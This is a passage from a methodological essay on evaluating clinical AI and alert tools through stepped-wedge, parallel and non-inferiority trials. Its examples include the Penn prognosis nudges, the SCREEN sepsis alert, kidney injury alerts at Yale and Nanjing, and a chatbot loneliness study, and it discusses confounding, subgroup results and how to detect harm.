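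The Penn trial had four steps, and its analysis included a fixed effect for each clinic group, which in a linear model is equivalent to φ = 1. The fall in the odds ratio from 4.5 to 2.62 could therefore have several causes. Conversations may already have been becoming more common, or the clinics that switched early may have held more of them from the start. But if clinicians responded better to the messages as the weeks passed, the model would have counted some of the tool's effect as a time trend, and 2.62 would be too low. If they tired of the messages, it would be too high.

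The most flexible remedy is to estimate a separate effect for each period since the switch and average them. Kenny and colleagues did this for an Australian trial that removed weekend services from 12 hospital wards. Patients stayed about 12% longer without the services under the standard model and about 26% longer under the flexible one. The flexible model's interval was also wider, and its estimate for the last period depends entirely on the wards that switched first. Analysts willing to assume that the effect levels off after a certain time can pool the later periods to gain precision.

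Researchers can also leave the weeks just after each switch out of the analysis. *A Framework for Parametric Time-Varying Treatment Effects in Multiple Intervention Stepped Wedge* (2026) finds in simulations that this reduces the bias but doesn't remove it when users adopt the tool slowly.

An effect may also change with the calendar. Learning starts when a clinic gets the tool, but a software update reaches every clinic on the same day. Lee (2024), in *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary*, shows that an analyst who models one kind of change when the other is occurring can get even the sign of the effect wrong. The standard model performs fairly well when the effect varies only with the calendar.

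### Clinics that drift apart and patients who return

The standard model uses the same period effects for every clinic, which is a strong assumption when one clinic treats lymphoma and another breast cancer. A new drug for one of these cancers could change how its doctors talk about prognosis without affecting the other clinic. If the clinic with the new drug started using the tool early, the estimate of the tool's effect would include the change due to the drug, making the tool look better or worse than it is.

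As a remedy, Hemming and colleagues suggest either fitting separate time trends for different types of clinic, such as those in different hospitals, or adding a random effect for each clinic in each period. The random effect allows patients seen at a clinic in the same month to resemble each other more than patients seen there in different months. *Robust analysis of stepped wedge trials using cluster‐level summaries within periods* notes that the standard model gives intervals that are too narrow when its assumptions fail, and proposes comparing clinics only within each period. This avoids assuming a shared trend but uses less of the data. The Penn trial had only eight groups, so more flexible models would probably have given much less precise results.

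The standard model also assumes that every observation comes from a different person, but the first Penn paper covers 26,059 encounters with 14,607 patients. To limit the influence of patients who came often, Manz and colleagues used only each patient's first encounter in a period, but one patient could still appear five times. *Analysis of Cohort Stepped Wedge Cluster‐Randomized Trials With Nonignorable Dropout* describes the usual solution, which is to add a random effect for each person. The Penn analysis instead allowed all encounters under one oncologist to be correlated, which accounts for repeat visits as long as patients keep the same oncologist.

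Repeat visits can also make an effect fade. A patient who had the conversation in July may not need another in September, so a clinic that has had the tool for months has fewer patients who still need one. The rate of conversations per encounter could then fall even if clinicians followed every prompt.

### Prediction or prompt

The trial tested the predictions together with the emails, lists and texts, so it can't show how much the predictions contributed. Manz and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that the most important component was the default of sending clinicians reminders unless they opted out.

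The tool seems to have increased conversations overall much more than it changed which patients had them, which hints that the predictions did less than one might think. If they mainly helped clinicians choose the right patients, the share of conversations held with high-risk patients should have grown after the switch. It rose only from 37% (59 of 158) to 40% (510 of 1,262), and in the first paper it was about half both before and after. The odds of a conversation roughly doubled even for patients below the threshold, about whom clinicians received no texts. Manz and colleagues suggest that clinicians got used to thinking about the risk of death, which would be an indirect effect of the predictions. The emails, which counted conversations with any patient, could explain the increase below the threshold just as well.

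Penn made the predictions and texts routine, then tested two additions to them. Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*. They randomized 66 clinical teams to receive weekly peer comparisons or not, and separately randomized 4,450 high-risk patients to receive a short questionnaire before their visit or not. In this factorial design, every patient counts in the test of each addition. The table shows how many patients had a recorded conversation within six months.

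| | No questionnaire | Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| No peer comparison | 11.2% (112 of 1,004) | 11.5% (115 of 997) |
| Peer comparison | 11.5% (136 of 1,179) | 14.1% (179 of 1,270) |

Neither addition made a visible difference alone. The hazard ratio for a conversation was 0.95 with the peer comparison and 0.99 with the questionnaire. If their effects were independent, the hazard ratio with both would be about 0.94. Takvorian and colleagues estimate that it was 1.55 times that (1.00 to 2.40, P = 0.049), or about 1.46 compared with neither.

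There is only weak evidence that a conversation is more likely when both doctor and patient are ready for it, though the idea is plausible. The researchers split their model at 50 days after seeing that the arms had diverged before then, which makes a P value just under 0.05 less convincing. In the raw six-month figures, the combination did 2.2 percentage points better than the sum of the separate differences. The interval runs from about −1.7 to 6.0, so it includes zero even before allowing for similarities between patients of the same team.

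The factorial trial varied both the peer comparison and the questionnaire, so it can separate their effects. It can't measure what the predictions or the texts contribute, because all four arms had them. The results suggest that peer comparisons weren't the main reason for the rise in 2019, although the interval for their effect (0.64 to 1.41) is also compatible with a moderate benefit.

Stepped-wedge trials can also test several tools, but the tools' effects are harder to separate if they change with time. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Time-varying treatment effect models in stepped-wedge cluster-randomized trials with multiple interventions*, consider a design in which every clinic gets one tool and adds another a period later. If the effects change with time, each later period shows only the sum of the first tool's effect after longer use and the second tool's effect after shorter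 use. Analysts can separate the two only by making an assumption about how they change, for instance that the first tool's effect stays constant. If some clinics start with one tool and some with the other, analysts can estimate the separate effects, provided that neither tool changes how well the other works.

The PONDER-ICU trial tested prompts without any predictive model. According to the PAIR Center at Penn, the trial ran in 17 intensive care units. One prompt asked clinicians to record their own prognosis for the patient, and the other asked whether they had offered comfort-focused care and, if not, why. Neither prompt shortened hospital stays, and Chen and colleagues found no effect with any of three statistical models. But Penn DBEI, the university's biostatistics department, reports that the question about comfort care was associated with earlier orders for that care and more discharges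 to hospice. A prompt can apparently change some decisions about dying patients without an algorithm's prediction.

### Treatment in the last two weeks of life

More conversations would matter most if patients' care then came closer to what they wanted. Neither Penn paper measured this directly. Manz and colleagues instead measured the share of patients who received chemotherapy or immunotherapy within 14 days of death, when it seldom helps. It fell from 10.4% (24 of 231) to 7.5% (72 of 957).

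The raw odds ratio was 0.70, with an interval from about 0.43 to 1.14, so the difference could easily be due to chance. After adjustment the odds ratio was 0.25 (0.11 to 0.57). Adjustment made this effect look much larger, although it had made the effect on conversations look smaller. Taken literally, an odds ratio of 0.25 means that about a quarter of the patients in the tool group would have received such treatment without the tool, more than twice the rate in the control group. The adjusted figure is fragile because the model had to estimate the effects of clinic and period from only 24 treated patients in the control group, about one for each clinic group in each control period.

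From week 17 every clinic had the tool, and follow-up ran until 20 April 2020. Many deaths in the tool group therefore occurred in months with no control clinics, including the start of the coronavirus pandemic, which disrupted cancer care. The share also fell least among patients whom the model had put at high risk, though one would expect the tool to affect them most. It went from 8.3% to 7.2% in this group, so most of the overall decline came from other patients. Deaths in hospital, intensive care and use of hospices hardly changed. Even with the tool, 69% of the patients who died had no recorded conversation.

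A later trial makes a reduction in late treatment more plausible. Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, studied 562 patients with advanced cancer whom an algorithm had selected at a network of community clinics. In one arm, the system ordered a consultation with a palliative care specialist by default, and doctors had to give a reason to cancel it. Of these patients, 44% had a consultation, compared with 8% under usual care. Among those who died, 6% received cancer drugs near the end of life, compared with 16% under usual care. The control group was treated over the same period, so a time trend can't explain the differences. The algorithm chose the patients in both arms, so the trial measured the effect of the default order but didn't test whether doctors could have chosen patients just as well by a simpler rule, such as the stage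 of the cancer.

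## Stepped-wedge trials of hospital alerts

The Penn trial randomized only eight clinic groups, and adjusting for clinic and time cut its odds ratio from 4.5 to 2.62. The results of three stepped-wedge trials in hospitals also depend on their statistical models. In two of them, slightly more patients died in periods with the tool than in periods without it, and adjustment reversed the difference.

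SCREEN tested an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in five Saudi hospitals. *Statistical analysis plan for the Stepped-wedge Cluster Randomized trial* (Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2021) describes the design, and Critical Care Reviews summarizes the results, which appeared in *JAMA* in 2025. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports a Houston trial of software that finds blocked brain arteries on scans. *Leveraging electronic medical records to evaluate a computerized decision support system* (Palm, Alaid and colleagues, 2025) reports on HELP, a German trial of guidance for treating staphylococcus bacteria in the blood.

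| | SCREEN | Houston trial | HELP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units that switched | 45 wards in 5 hospitals | 4 hospitals | 134 wards in 5 hospitals |
| Patients | 60,055 | 243 | 5,056 |
| Main outcome | Death in hospital within 90 days | Minutes from arrival to start of clot removal | Death in hospital |
| Without the tool (raw) | 3.1% | 100 (median) | 26% |
| With the tool (raw) | 3.2% | 88 (median) | 28% |
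| Adjusted effect of the tool | Risk ratio 0.85 (0.77 to 0.93) | 11.2 minutes faster (4.2 to 18.2) | 3 points lower (90% interval: 6 points lower to no difference) |

### A sepsis alert with a simple rule

SCREEN's alert uses a simple rule rather than machine learning. According to NEJM Journal Watch, it appears when a patient has at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. The trial tests whether a warning leads to treatment that saves lives, but it can't show whether a trained model would recognize sepsis better.

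Nine groups of five wards received the alert in random order between October 2019 and July 2021, usually two months apart. On wards still waiting, the system applied the rule without showing alerts. Because wards started at different times, most patients in the alert periods arrived after the pandemic had begun, and 11.8% of them had COVID-19 at admission, compared with 5.2% in the control periods.

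The raw death rates were 3.2% with the alert (937 of 29,442) and 3.1% without it (961 of 30,613), a risk ratio of 1.01. If the adjusted ratio of 0.85 is right, patients in the alert periods would have died about 19% more often than patients in the other periods had nobody seen the alerts. COVID-19 alone could explain that gap if patients who had it died about 4.4 times as often as other patients, say 12% against 2.7%. That ratio is plausible for 2020 and 2021, but the alert's apparent benefit depends on it. By the same calculation, the alert's risk ratio would be 0.91 if patients with COVID-19 died three times as often as other patients, and 0.80 if they died six times as often.

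It isn't clear how well the model accounted for the pandemic. Arabi and colleagues planned to adjust for the hospital and for whether a ward was reserved for COVID-19, and to treat wards and periods as random effects. The standard stepped-wedge model has one effect for each period, shared by all wards. If SCREEN's analysis instead used a separate random effect for each ward in each period, it would have widened the interval without removing a trend common to all wards.

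The treatment that followed the alerts also seems too limited to explain a 15% reduction in deaths. Critical Care Reviews reports one death averted for every 206 patients screened. Among patients who met the rule, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours when staff could see the alert and 6.8% when they couldn't. Only about 15% of patients met the rule, so extra fluids reached roughly one in 90 of those screened. That would mean one life saved for every two or three patients who received extra fluids. Earlier antibiotics may have helped as well, but the true effect is probably smaller than the published one.

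Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* calls the benefit minuscule and objects that the trial counted only deaths in hospital. It also points to signs of overtreatment. With the alert, the adjusted odds of an emergency call for cardiac arrest were 24% higher, of starting dialysis 20% higher, and of a *Clostridioides difficile* infection, which antibiotics can bring on, 30% higher. The pandemic may have caused some of these increases. But the estimates come from much the same kind of model as the fall in deaths, so it would be odd to dismiss them while trusting the mortality result.

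### Eleven minutes in Houston

The Houston software, made by Viz.AI, uses machine learning to read a scan of the brain's arteries and alerts the stroke team by phone, on average within five minutes. The app also lets the team view the scan and message each other. The trial included patients who had a thrombectomy, in which a doctor removes the clot through a catheter.

Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues chose a stepped-wedge design because earlier before-and-after studies couldn't separate the software's effect from hospitals' constant efforts to treat strokes faster. Yet their main model had no term for time. When they added one, the estimated effect hardly changed, at 11.3 minutes, but the interval became about 50% wider, from 0.5 to 22.1 minutes.

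Deaths fell from 31% (44 of 140) to 13% (13 of 103), which is hard to attribute to saving 11 minutes, especially as disability after 90 days didn't clearly change. The patients treated before and after the switch probably differed, perhaps by chance or perhaps because the software, which is designed to find blocked arteries, changed who had the procedure. If it brought in patients with simpler blockages, average treatment times could fall without anyone working faster. The share of treated patients with blockages of the internal carotid, the large artery in the neck, fell from 21% to 13%, though this may also be chance.

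### Inference from four hospitals

An analyst can test the Houston result using only the random order in which the hospitals switched. The analyst recalculates the result for every order that the draw could have produced and counts how many look at least as favourable as the real one. The researchers deliberately put the academic hospital last, because its many trainees needed more preparation, which left six possible orders instead of 24. If the software did nothing, the real order would still give the most favourable result one time in six, so this test cannot produce a P value below 0.17. The published P value, below 0.01, therefore depends on the model's assumptions about how patients and hospitals vary.

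Analysts who rely on a model can still correct it for a small number of clusters. The usual 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × standard error

Using 1.96 assumes that the researchers know how much hospitals vary, but four hospitals are too few to estimate this well. A corrected interval replaces 1.96 with a larger multiplier from the t-distribution. This multiplier depends on the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information about the variation. It is 2.02 with 40 degrees of freedom and 3.18 with three, which is one fewer than the number of Houston hospitals.

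Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues describe no such correction in their main paper. With the larger multiplier and the published standard error, the time-adjusted interval would run from 29 minutes faster to 6 minutes slower. Three degrees of freedom is a cautious choice, but the wide interval shows that the data support few firm conclusions without strong assumptions.

Arabi and colleagues planned two corrections for SCREEN, although it had far more clusters. The Satterthwaite method estimates the degrees of freedom from the data. The jackknife refits the model with one cluster left out each time, which shows whether a single ward drives the result. It then calculates the standard error from the spread of the estimates.

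These methods measure the uncertainty more accurately, but they can't remove the effects of other changes that happen to coincide with the software's launch. If one Houston hospital had hired a second night team in the month its software went live, the estimate would include the new team's effect. Such coincidences tend to cancel out across 45 wards but may not across only four sites.

### A decision tree that few doctors opened

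HELP included many wards, but doctors didn't use its tool much. The tool, again not machine learning, is an interactive decision tree that helps doctors decide on tests and antibiotics until a specialist is available. The original design would have used the patient's record automatically, but that version needed a lengthy certification under the European Union's rules for medical devices, so the team built one in which doctors enter the facts themselves. Hospital IT departments then blocked a planned link from laboratory reports to the tool.

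After the trial, 40 physicians answered a survey. Nineteen had used the tool, 16 of them in only about a quarter of their cases. Use per patient is unknown because staff councils opposed electronic monitoring.

The trial mainly aimed to show that the tool was non-inferior, meaning that it didn't raise hospital deaths by more than five percentage points. It succeeded, since the interval for the difference ran from a six-point decrease to no change. But low use makes non-inferiority easier to show, because a tool can't harm patients if clinicians don't open it. The tool failed the same test for death or relapse within 90 days among patients with *Staphylococcus aureus*, the more dangerous type, because the interval extended to a six-point increase. The researchers had also hoped to reduce use of the antibiotic vancomycin in the other patients, but it hardly changed.

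The model again reversed the raw result. For *S. aureus*, the crude hospital death rate was 29% without the tool (129 of 448 patients) and 34% with it (123 of 364), but the model estimated 35% without the tool and 27% with it. Palm and colleagues give the crude rates as 40% and 51% because they divide deaths by survivors instead of by all patients.

The cause of this reversal is unclear. Adding COVID-19 diagnoses to the main mortality model made little difference. Across the whole trial, patients were on ventilators less often in the tool periods (29% against 42%), which doesn't suggest that they were sicker. Palm and colleagues adjusted for time since the start of the study, apparently with a single straight-line trend, which can't capture a pandemic that came in waves. The safest reading is that HELP found no sign of a large harm from offering a tool that doctors seldom used.

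### Late starts, early notice and long stays

In a stepped-wedge trial, every site must be ready on its scheduled date. Legal difficulties delayed two of the five HELP hospitals, which had to shorten the time between steps from two months to six weeks. In SCREEN, hospitals turned some wards into intensive care units, and the researchers excluded those wards while the change lasted. The researchers also extended two periods from two months to three when admissions fell by more than half.

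Arabi and colleagues planned an intention-to-treat analysis that would count each ward as having the alert from its scheduled date, even if a technical fault kept the alert off. A ward may install the alert late for the same reason that its patients do badly, such as a staff shortage.

Staff also know in advance when their tool will be switched on. SCREEN's wards learned their date a month ahead so that they could train, and in Houston the software company taught for two days at each hospital two or three weeks before activation. If care improves during the preparation, the last control weeks look better and the tool's effect looks smaller. Staff could also put off other improvements until the new system arrives, which would make the effect look larger.

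Patients who are in hospital when their ward switches from control to alerts can receive care under both conditions. In HELP, patients stayed 32 days on average and each ward switched once in about 20 months, so up to 5% of patients could have been affected. Patients who transfer between wards can also receive care under both conditions. SCREEN counted patients by the first ward they entered, and nurses acknowledged alerts for 12% of the control patients who met the alert rule, even though those alerts were supposed to be hidden.

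The pandemic may have changed the number of alerts as well as the patients. Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a jump in alerts from a widely used sepsis model when the pandemic began, although the hospitals had fewer patients. A ward that switches during such a surge starts with many more alerts than one that switched a few months earlier, so its staff may tire of them sooner.

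### Trials under way in Korea and Brazil

VITAL-MD is a stepped-wedge trial of DeepCARS, a deep-learning system that uses four routine vital signs to predict cardiac arrest within 24 hours. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*. They recruited patients in four Korean hospitals from April 2025 to March 2026, a full year, to cover every season. They chose the stepped wedge so that each hospital could serve as its own control, and they expect results in 2027.

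The researchers hope to detect a fall in cardiac arrests from 6.7% to 4.0% among about 7,000 patients whose score crosses the alert threshold. The system also calculates scores in the control periods without showing them to clinicians. Limiting the analysis to flagged patients focuses it on those the tool could help, but as in the Kenyan clinics, the flagged group can change once staff see the alerts. In SCREEN, 17.6% of patients met the rule in control periods and 14.6% in alert periods. Kim and colleagues will also analyse all patients, which should show whether such a change affects the result.

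They leave a seven-day gap around each switch and exclude patients who were in hospital under both conditions from the main analysis. This avoids mixed exposure but removes long-stay patients mainly from the control periods, because patients admitted after the switch can't have been in hospital before it. If long-stay patients are sicker, excluding them makes usual care look slightly better than it was. A planned sensitivity analysis includes these patients.

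Four hospitals can adopt the tool in 24 different orders, so if the order is fully random, a test based only on that order cannot give a P value below 1 in 24, or about 0.04. Kim and colleagues plan a between-within correction, which divides the degrees of freedom into between-hospital and within-hospital parts. Because every hospital adopts the tool partway through the trial, statistical software may assign the tool's effect to the much larger within-hospital part and correct very little. Which part is used could decide whether the result counts as significant.

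The LuAna trial in Brazil randomizes cities. In *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, Bueno da Silva, de Andrade and colleagues (2026) plan to compare how often general practitioners recognize five abnormalities on chest X-rays with and without AI, using specialist radiologists' readings as the standard. They designed the trial to detect a rise from 67% to 77%. Data collection began in January 2026, and they expected to finish in September and publish in January 2027.

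The nine cities enter in three batches, each a small stepped-wedge trial. A city that isn't ready can join a later batch without delaying the others, which seems wise, since only three of 13 centres were ready two months before the start. If each batch has three cities that switch one at a time, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible orders, so nine cities can give much stronger evidence than four hospitals.

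Doctors in LuAna upload the X-rays themselves and know whether they have the AI, so they might submit harder cases when it is available. Their unaided readings offer a partial check, because doctors in the AI periods record their own reading before seeing the AI's and then revise it. If these first readings are less accurate than those in the control periods, either the cases have become harder or the doctors have started to rely on the chance to revise.

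### When a parallel trial would do better

Investigators give ethical and practical reasons for using the stepped wedge. The Houston team hesitated to withhold the software for long because regulators had already cleared it and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, paid hospitals extra for using it. Bueno da Silva and colleagues argue that every city should get a tool they expect to help, and that a phased start suits the health service. They acknowledge a debate about delayed access and about whether promising everyone the tool is compatible with real doubt about its value.

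Researchers can also promise every ward the alert in a parallel trial. SCREEN could have given the alert to 22 wards at the start and to the other 23 at the end. The pandemic would then have reached both arms at the same time, so a simple comparison between them would have been informative. This design would also have provided more direct evidence, with 5,060 same-period comparisons between a ward with the alert and a ward without it over ten periods. SCREEN's schedule allowed 3,000, with none in the first and last periods, when all wards were in the same condition.

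A parallel trial would also have left 23 wards without the alert until the results were known. In a stepped-wedge trial, every site has the tool by the end, regardless of the results. This is a practical concern here because dialysis and infections increased.

The main statistical argument for the stepped wedge is that it compares each ward with its own past, so lasting differences between wards largely cancel out. Arabi and colleagues assumed an intraclass correlation of 0.22 and about 1,450 patients per ward. With those values, a parallel trial that only compared wards with one another would have a design effect of about 320. But a parallel trial can also use each ward's past if researchers collect outcomes for a few months before it starts. Most hospitals already record these data.

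A stepped-wedge design is easier to justify when there are very few units. In a parallel trial, four hospitals can form two arms of two in only six ways, so a two-sided randomization test can't give a P value below 0.33. For VITAL-MD, the better alternative might have been to randomize wards, as the American CONCERN trial did with 74. But one rapid response team serves the whole hospital and could carry what it learns from one ward to another.

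Phased installation is another good reason to use a stepped-wedge design, if the hospital really can't install the tool everywhere at once. SCREEN's alert was already running silently on every ward, so the limit was probably how fast the team could train staff. At the University of Wisconsin, the health system had bought licences for software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinician's note, but it couldn't bring in all its users at once. Afshar, Resnik and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* how the team made the rollout a trial by randomizing its order. They assigned 66 clinicians individually to three waves over 24 weeks, and the main outcome was a questionnaire on well-being.

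The health system would have paid for the licences anyway, so randomizing the order added little cost. Randomizing individuals avoids the problem of having few clusters, and the trial's 24 weeks leave less time for trends to affect the results than SCREEN's 22 months. The questionnaire is the weak point, because clinicians know whether they have the software and those still waiting may be impatient for it.

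Before the trial, 20 clinicians piloted the software. Their time on notes fell by about 20 minutes a day between the first and last two weeks, but there was no control group, so this could be a time trend. The pilot also exposed a fault in a new note template, which left out the list of diagnoses. The accuracy of diagnostic coding fell from 79% to 35% until the team restored the list. If this had happened during the trial, it would have affected only clinicians who already had the software, and the drop would have looked like an effect of the AI.

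## Trials that looked for harm

The researchers designed SCREEN to test whether a sepsis alert reduced deaths. They also found that patients on wards with the alert started dialysis more often and had more recorded infections. AI advice could also cause harm that wouldn't appear in hospital records, for instance if doctors get worse at working without a tool or chatbot users see less of their friends. Ruling out harm requires different methods from finding a benefit, and often more participants.

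### A correct alert and more deaths at two hospitals

Acute kidney injury is a sudden drop in the kidneys' ability to filter blood. It causes no symptoms, and doctors record it in fewer than half of hospital patients who have it. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested an alert for the condition at six hospitals in the Yale New Haven Health System. The alert applied a fixed rule to the rise in creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood. The same rule defines the condition, so the alert was almost always right. Laboratory errors triggered it for only 11 of the 6,030 patients.

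The record system randomly assigned each patient to an arm. In the alert arm, a pop-up linking to a list of suggested tests appeared whenever someone who could write orders for the patient opened the chart. In the control arm, the system only logged the alerts. The researchers randomized patients rather than clinicians because each patient sees many clinicians during a stay. They made the sample 20% larger, which is enough to offset a contamination rate of about 9%.

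Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with the alert and 20.9% of those without it had died, started dialysis or developed a more severe kidney injury (risk ratio 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13). Clinicians responded only slightly to the alert. They ordered a fluid drip for 38.4% of patients with the alert and 34.8% of those without it, and recorded the diagnosis for 70% and 63%, respectively.

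The overall death rate was the same in both arms, but the hospitals differed.

| Deaths within 14 days | With the alert | Without the alert | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 of 2,680 (7.9%) | 232 of 2,585 (9.0%) | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 of 379 (15.6%) | 33 of 386 (8.5%) | 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72) |
| All six | 272 of 3,059 (8.9%) | 265 of 2,971 (8.9%) | |

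The alert arm had about 27 more deaths at the non-teaching hospitals than it would have had at the control arm's death rates, and about 27 fewer at the teaching hospitals.

### How far to trust the subgroup

The trial randomized patients within each hospital, so the comparison at the two non-teaching hospitals is as fair as at the other four. Wilson and colleagues had planned to analyze each hospital separately, and they added a formal test for differences between hospitals before the alert went live at the sites where more patients died. Two years before the trial, 8.6% of similar patients at the non-teaching hospitals died, which suggests that the death rate in the alert arm was unusually high, rather than the rate in the control arm being unusually low.

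The researchers grouped hospitals by teaching status only after seeing the results. The planned test, which compared all six hospitals, gave a P value of 0.05, while the comparison of teaching with non-teaching hospitals gave 0.001. Six hospitals can be divided into two groups in 31 ways. If the researchers would have reported whichever division looked most striking, a cautious correction would multiply 0.001 by 31, giving about 0.03. This correction is probably too harsh, since teaching status is an obvious way to divide hospitals, but it doesn't account for the other outcomes in which a difference could have appeared.

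The size of the effect is also hard to explain. An alert can harm patients only by changing what somebody does. At the non-teaching hospitals, 7 more patients in every 100 died with the alert than without it, but across the whole trial only about 4 more in every 100 received a fluid drip. Wilson and colleagues found that none of the factors they checked, which were fluids, drugs, consultations and the number of other alerts, accounted for the extra deaths.

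Striking subgroup results tend to be exaggerated. Suppose a reader had expected, with 95% confidence, that the true risk ratio for any group of hospitals would lie between about 0.68 and 1.48. A precision-weighted average of that expectation and the observed 1.82, taken on a logarithmic scale, gives an estimate of about 1.34 (1.01 to 1.77). On these assumptions, some harm remains likely, but much less than the raw figures suggest.

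Wilson and colleagues say that the subgroup result should only generate hypotheses. Yet they write that their assumption of minimal risk, which had allowed them to enrol patients without consent, "proved incorrect". That claim goes further than the evidence, but the subgroup result is still a good reason for any hospital with such an alert to check its own death rate.

The group then tried more specific advice. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) studied alerts about drugs that can worsen a kidney injury. *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (Zoler, 2022) reports that doctors stopped more of these drugs among over 5,000 patients and outcomes improved in one subgroup. That benefit deserves the same caution as the deaths in the first trial. In *Early, Individualized Recommendations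 for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, a specialist team sent advice about each patient at seven hospitals. According to Rethinking Clinical Trials, clinicians carried out 34% of the recommendations within a day, versus 24% under usual care, but clinical outcomes didn't improve.

### Why "no significant difference" does not establish safety

*Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested a kidney alert that substantially changed care at a hospital in Nanjing. With the alert, 82.6% of patients received new intravenous fluids, compared with 61.8% without it. The alert also halved the use of a class of painkillers that can damage the kidneys. Kidney function didn't clearly improve. In hospital, 19.9% of patients with the alert died, compared with 17.7% of those without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

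The interval for the difference in deaths runs from 1.1 percentage points fewer with the alert to 5.4 points more. The result is therefore compatible with the alert preventing one death for every 90 patients or causing one extra death for every 19. Dialysis was also more common with the alert (18.8% against 15.9%), with an interval from 0.2 points lower to 6.1 points higher. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, a meta-analysis, links such alerts to more dialysis, though patients may have needed some of it.

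A small trial can easily miss serious harm. If 26 of 100 patients die with a tool and 18 of 100 die without it, the P value is about 0.17. Treating a nonsignificant result like this as proof of safety would give developers a reason to run small trials instead of large ones.

In a non-inferiority trial such as HELP, researchers presume that the tool is unacceptably harmful until the data show otherwise. Before the trial starts, they choose a margin, the largest increase in harm they would accept, and the whole confidence interval for the increase must lie below it. The Nanjing alert would fail with a margin of five percentage points for hospital deaths. In the Yale trial, the interval for the difference in deaths ran from −1.7 to 1.1 points, so that alert would pass with a margin of two points and fail with a margin of one.

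The sample size formula from the Kenyan trial also works here, with the margin replacing the expected difference and the same rate of harm assumed in both arms. At a death rate of 9%, a margin of two percentage points requires about 3,200 patients per arm, and a margin of one point requires about 12,800. Researchers therefore have a reason to choose a wide margin, so it matters whether the tool's expected benefit would justify the harm that margin allows. HELP allowed five extra deaths per 100 patients, which seems high for a trial of a decision tree.

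Harm at some sites can also go undetected when the margin is set for the average patient. The Yale alert would have met a margin of two percentage points overall, despite a seven-point increase in the death rate at two hospitals.

### Who can stop a trial

An independent monitoring board sees the results by arm while a trial is running, so it can notice that one arm is doing worse even when the researchers don't know which patients are in which arm. Wilson and colleagues' board reviewed their trial four times, with one formal analysis after half the patients had enrolled.

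Stopping rules set how strong the evidence must be for a board to stop a trial early. If researchers test for a difference at the usual 5% level halfway through and again at the end, the chance of a false positive rises to about 8%. With five evenly spaced tests, it is about 14%. The Yale trial therefore had stricter guidelines for the halfway point, which were to stop for benefit if the P value was 0.001 or lower and for harm if it was 0.005 or lower. Requiring less evidence for harm makes sense because continuing would expose more patients to it.

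The board looked only at totals for all six hospitals. By the end of the trial, the P value for deaths at the two non-teaching hospitals was 0.003, which would have met the threshold for harm if it had applied to them. Checking each of the six hospitals separately at 0.005 would give a false alarm at about 3% of reviews, which seems acceptable. Separate checks might still have missed the problem at the halfway point, because the alert started later at the non-teaching hospitals and fewer patients had enrolled there.

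### When no harm has happened yet

Some harms are so rare that a trial may record none. If each patient has a probability p of being harmed, the chance that n patients all escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit for p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

When a trial records no events among n patients, the rule of three puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the true rate at about 3/n. After 300 patients without an event, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. In the Kenyan trial, the panel attributed none of the serious events among the 4,693 patients in the tool arm to AI Consult, so the upper limit is about 1 in 1,600, provided the panel would have recognized every case. At that rate, a million visits could include about 640 serious events caused by the tool.

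Researchers need 30,000 patients without an event to bring the limit down to 1 in 10,000, and more if patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. The rule works for harms that would hardly ever occur without the tool, such as a dangerous dose that the software suggested. Deaths occur in both arms, so researchers have to compare the two.

### Chatbots and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. All nine resulting groups used the chatbot.

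Participants chose how long to talk, averaging 5.3 minutes a day with a range of 1 to 28. Those who talked longer were lonelier at the end, socialized less and depended more on the chatbot emotionally, even after adjustment for their starting scores. This is an as-used comparison, like the one in TRICORDER. A breakup in the second week, for example, may make someone lonelier and also lead them to talk to the chatbot more.

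Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did socializing. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because no group went without a chatbot.

Even the comparisons between randomized groups are less secure than they look. Fang and colleagues found that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users, but only after adjusting for time spent. The type of chatbot affected that time: people averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice. The adjustment therefore compares voice users with text users who were unusually keen, and keen users may have been lonelier to begin with. In a linear model,

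unadjusted difference = adjusted difference + (effect of usage × difference in usage)

For the engaging voice, the adjusted difference in loneliness was −0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4, and the coefficient for usage was 0.03. If that coefficient is per minute of daily use, the unadjusted difference is −0.03 + 0.03 × 1.81, or about +0.02. For emotional dependence, the same calculation changes the difference from −0.11 to +0.07. If so, assigning people to the engaging voice made them no less lonely or dependent, and perhaps slightly more so.

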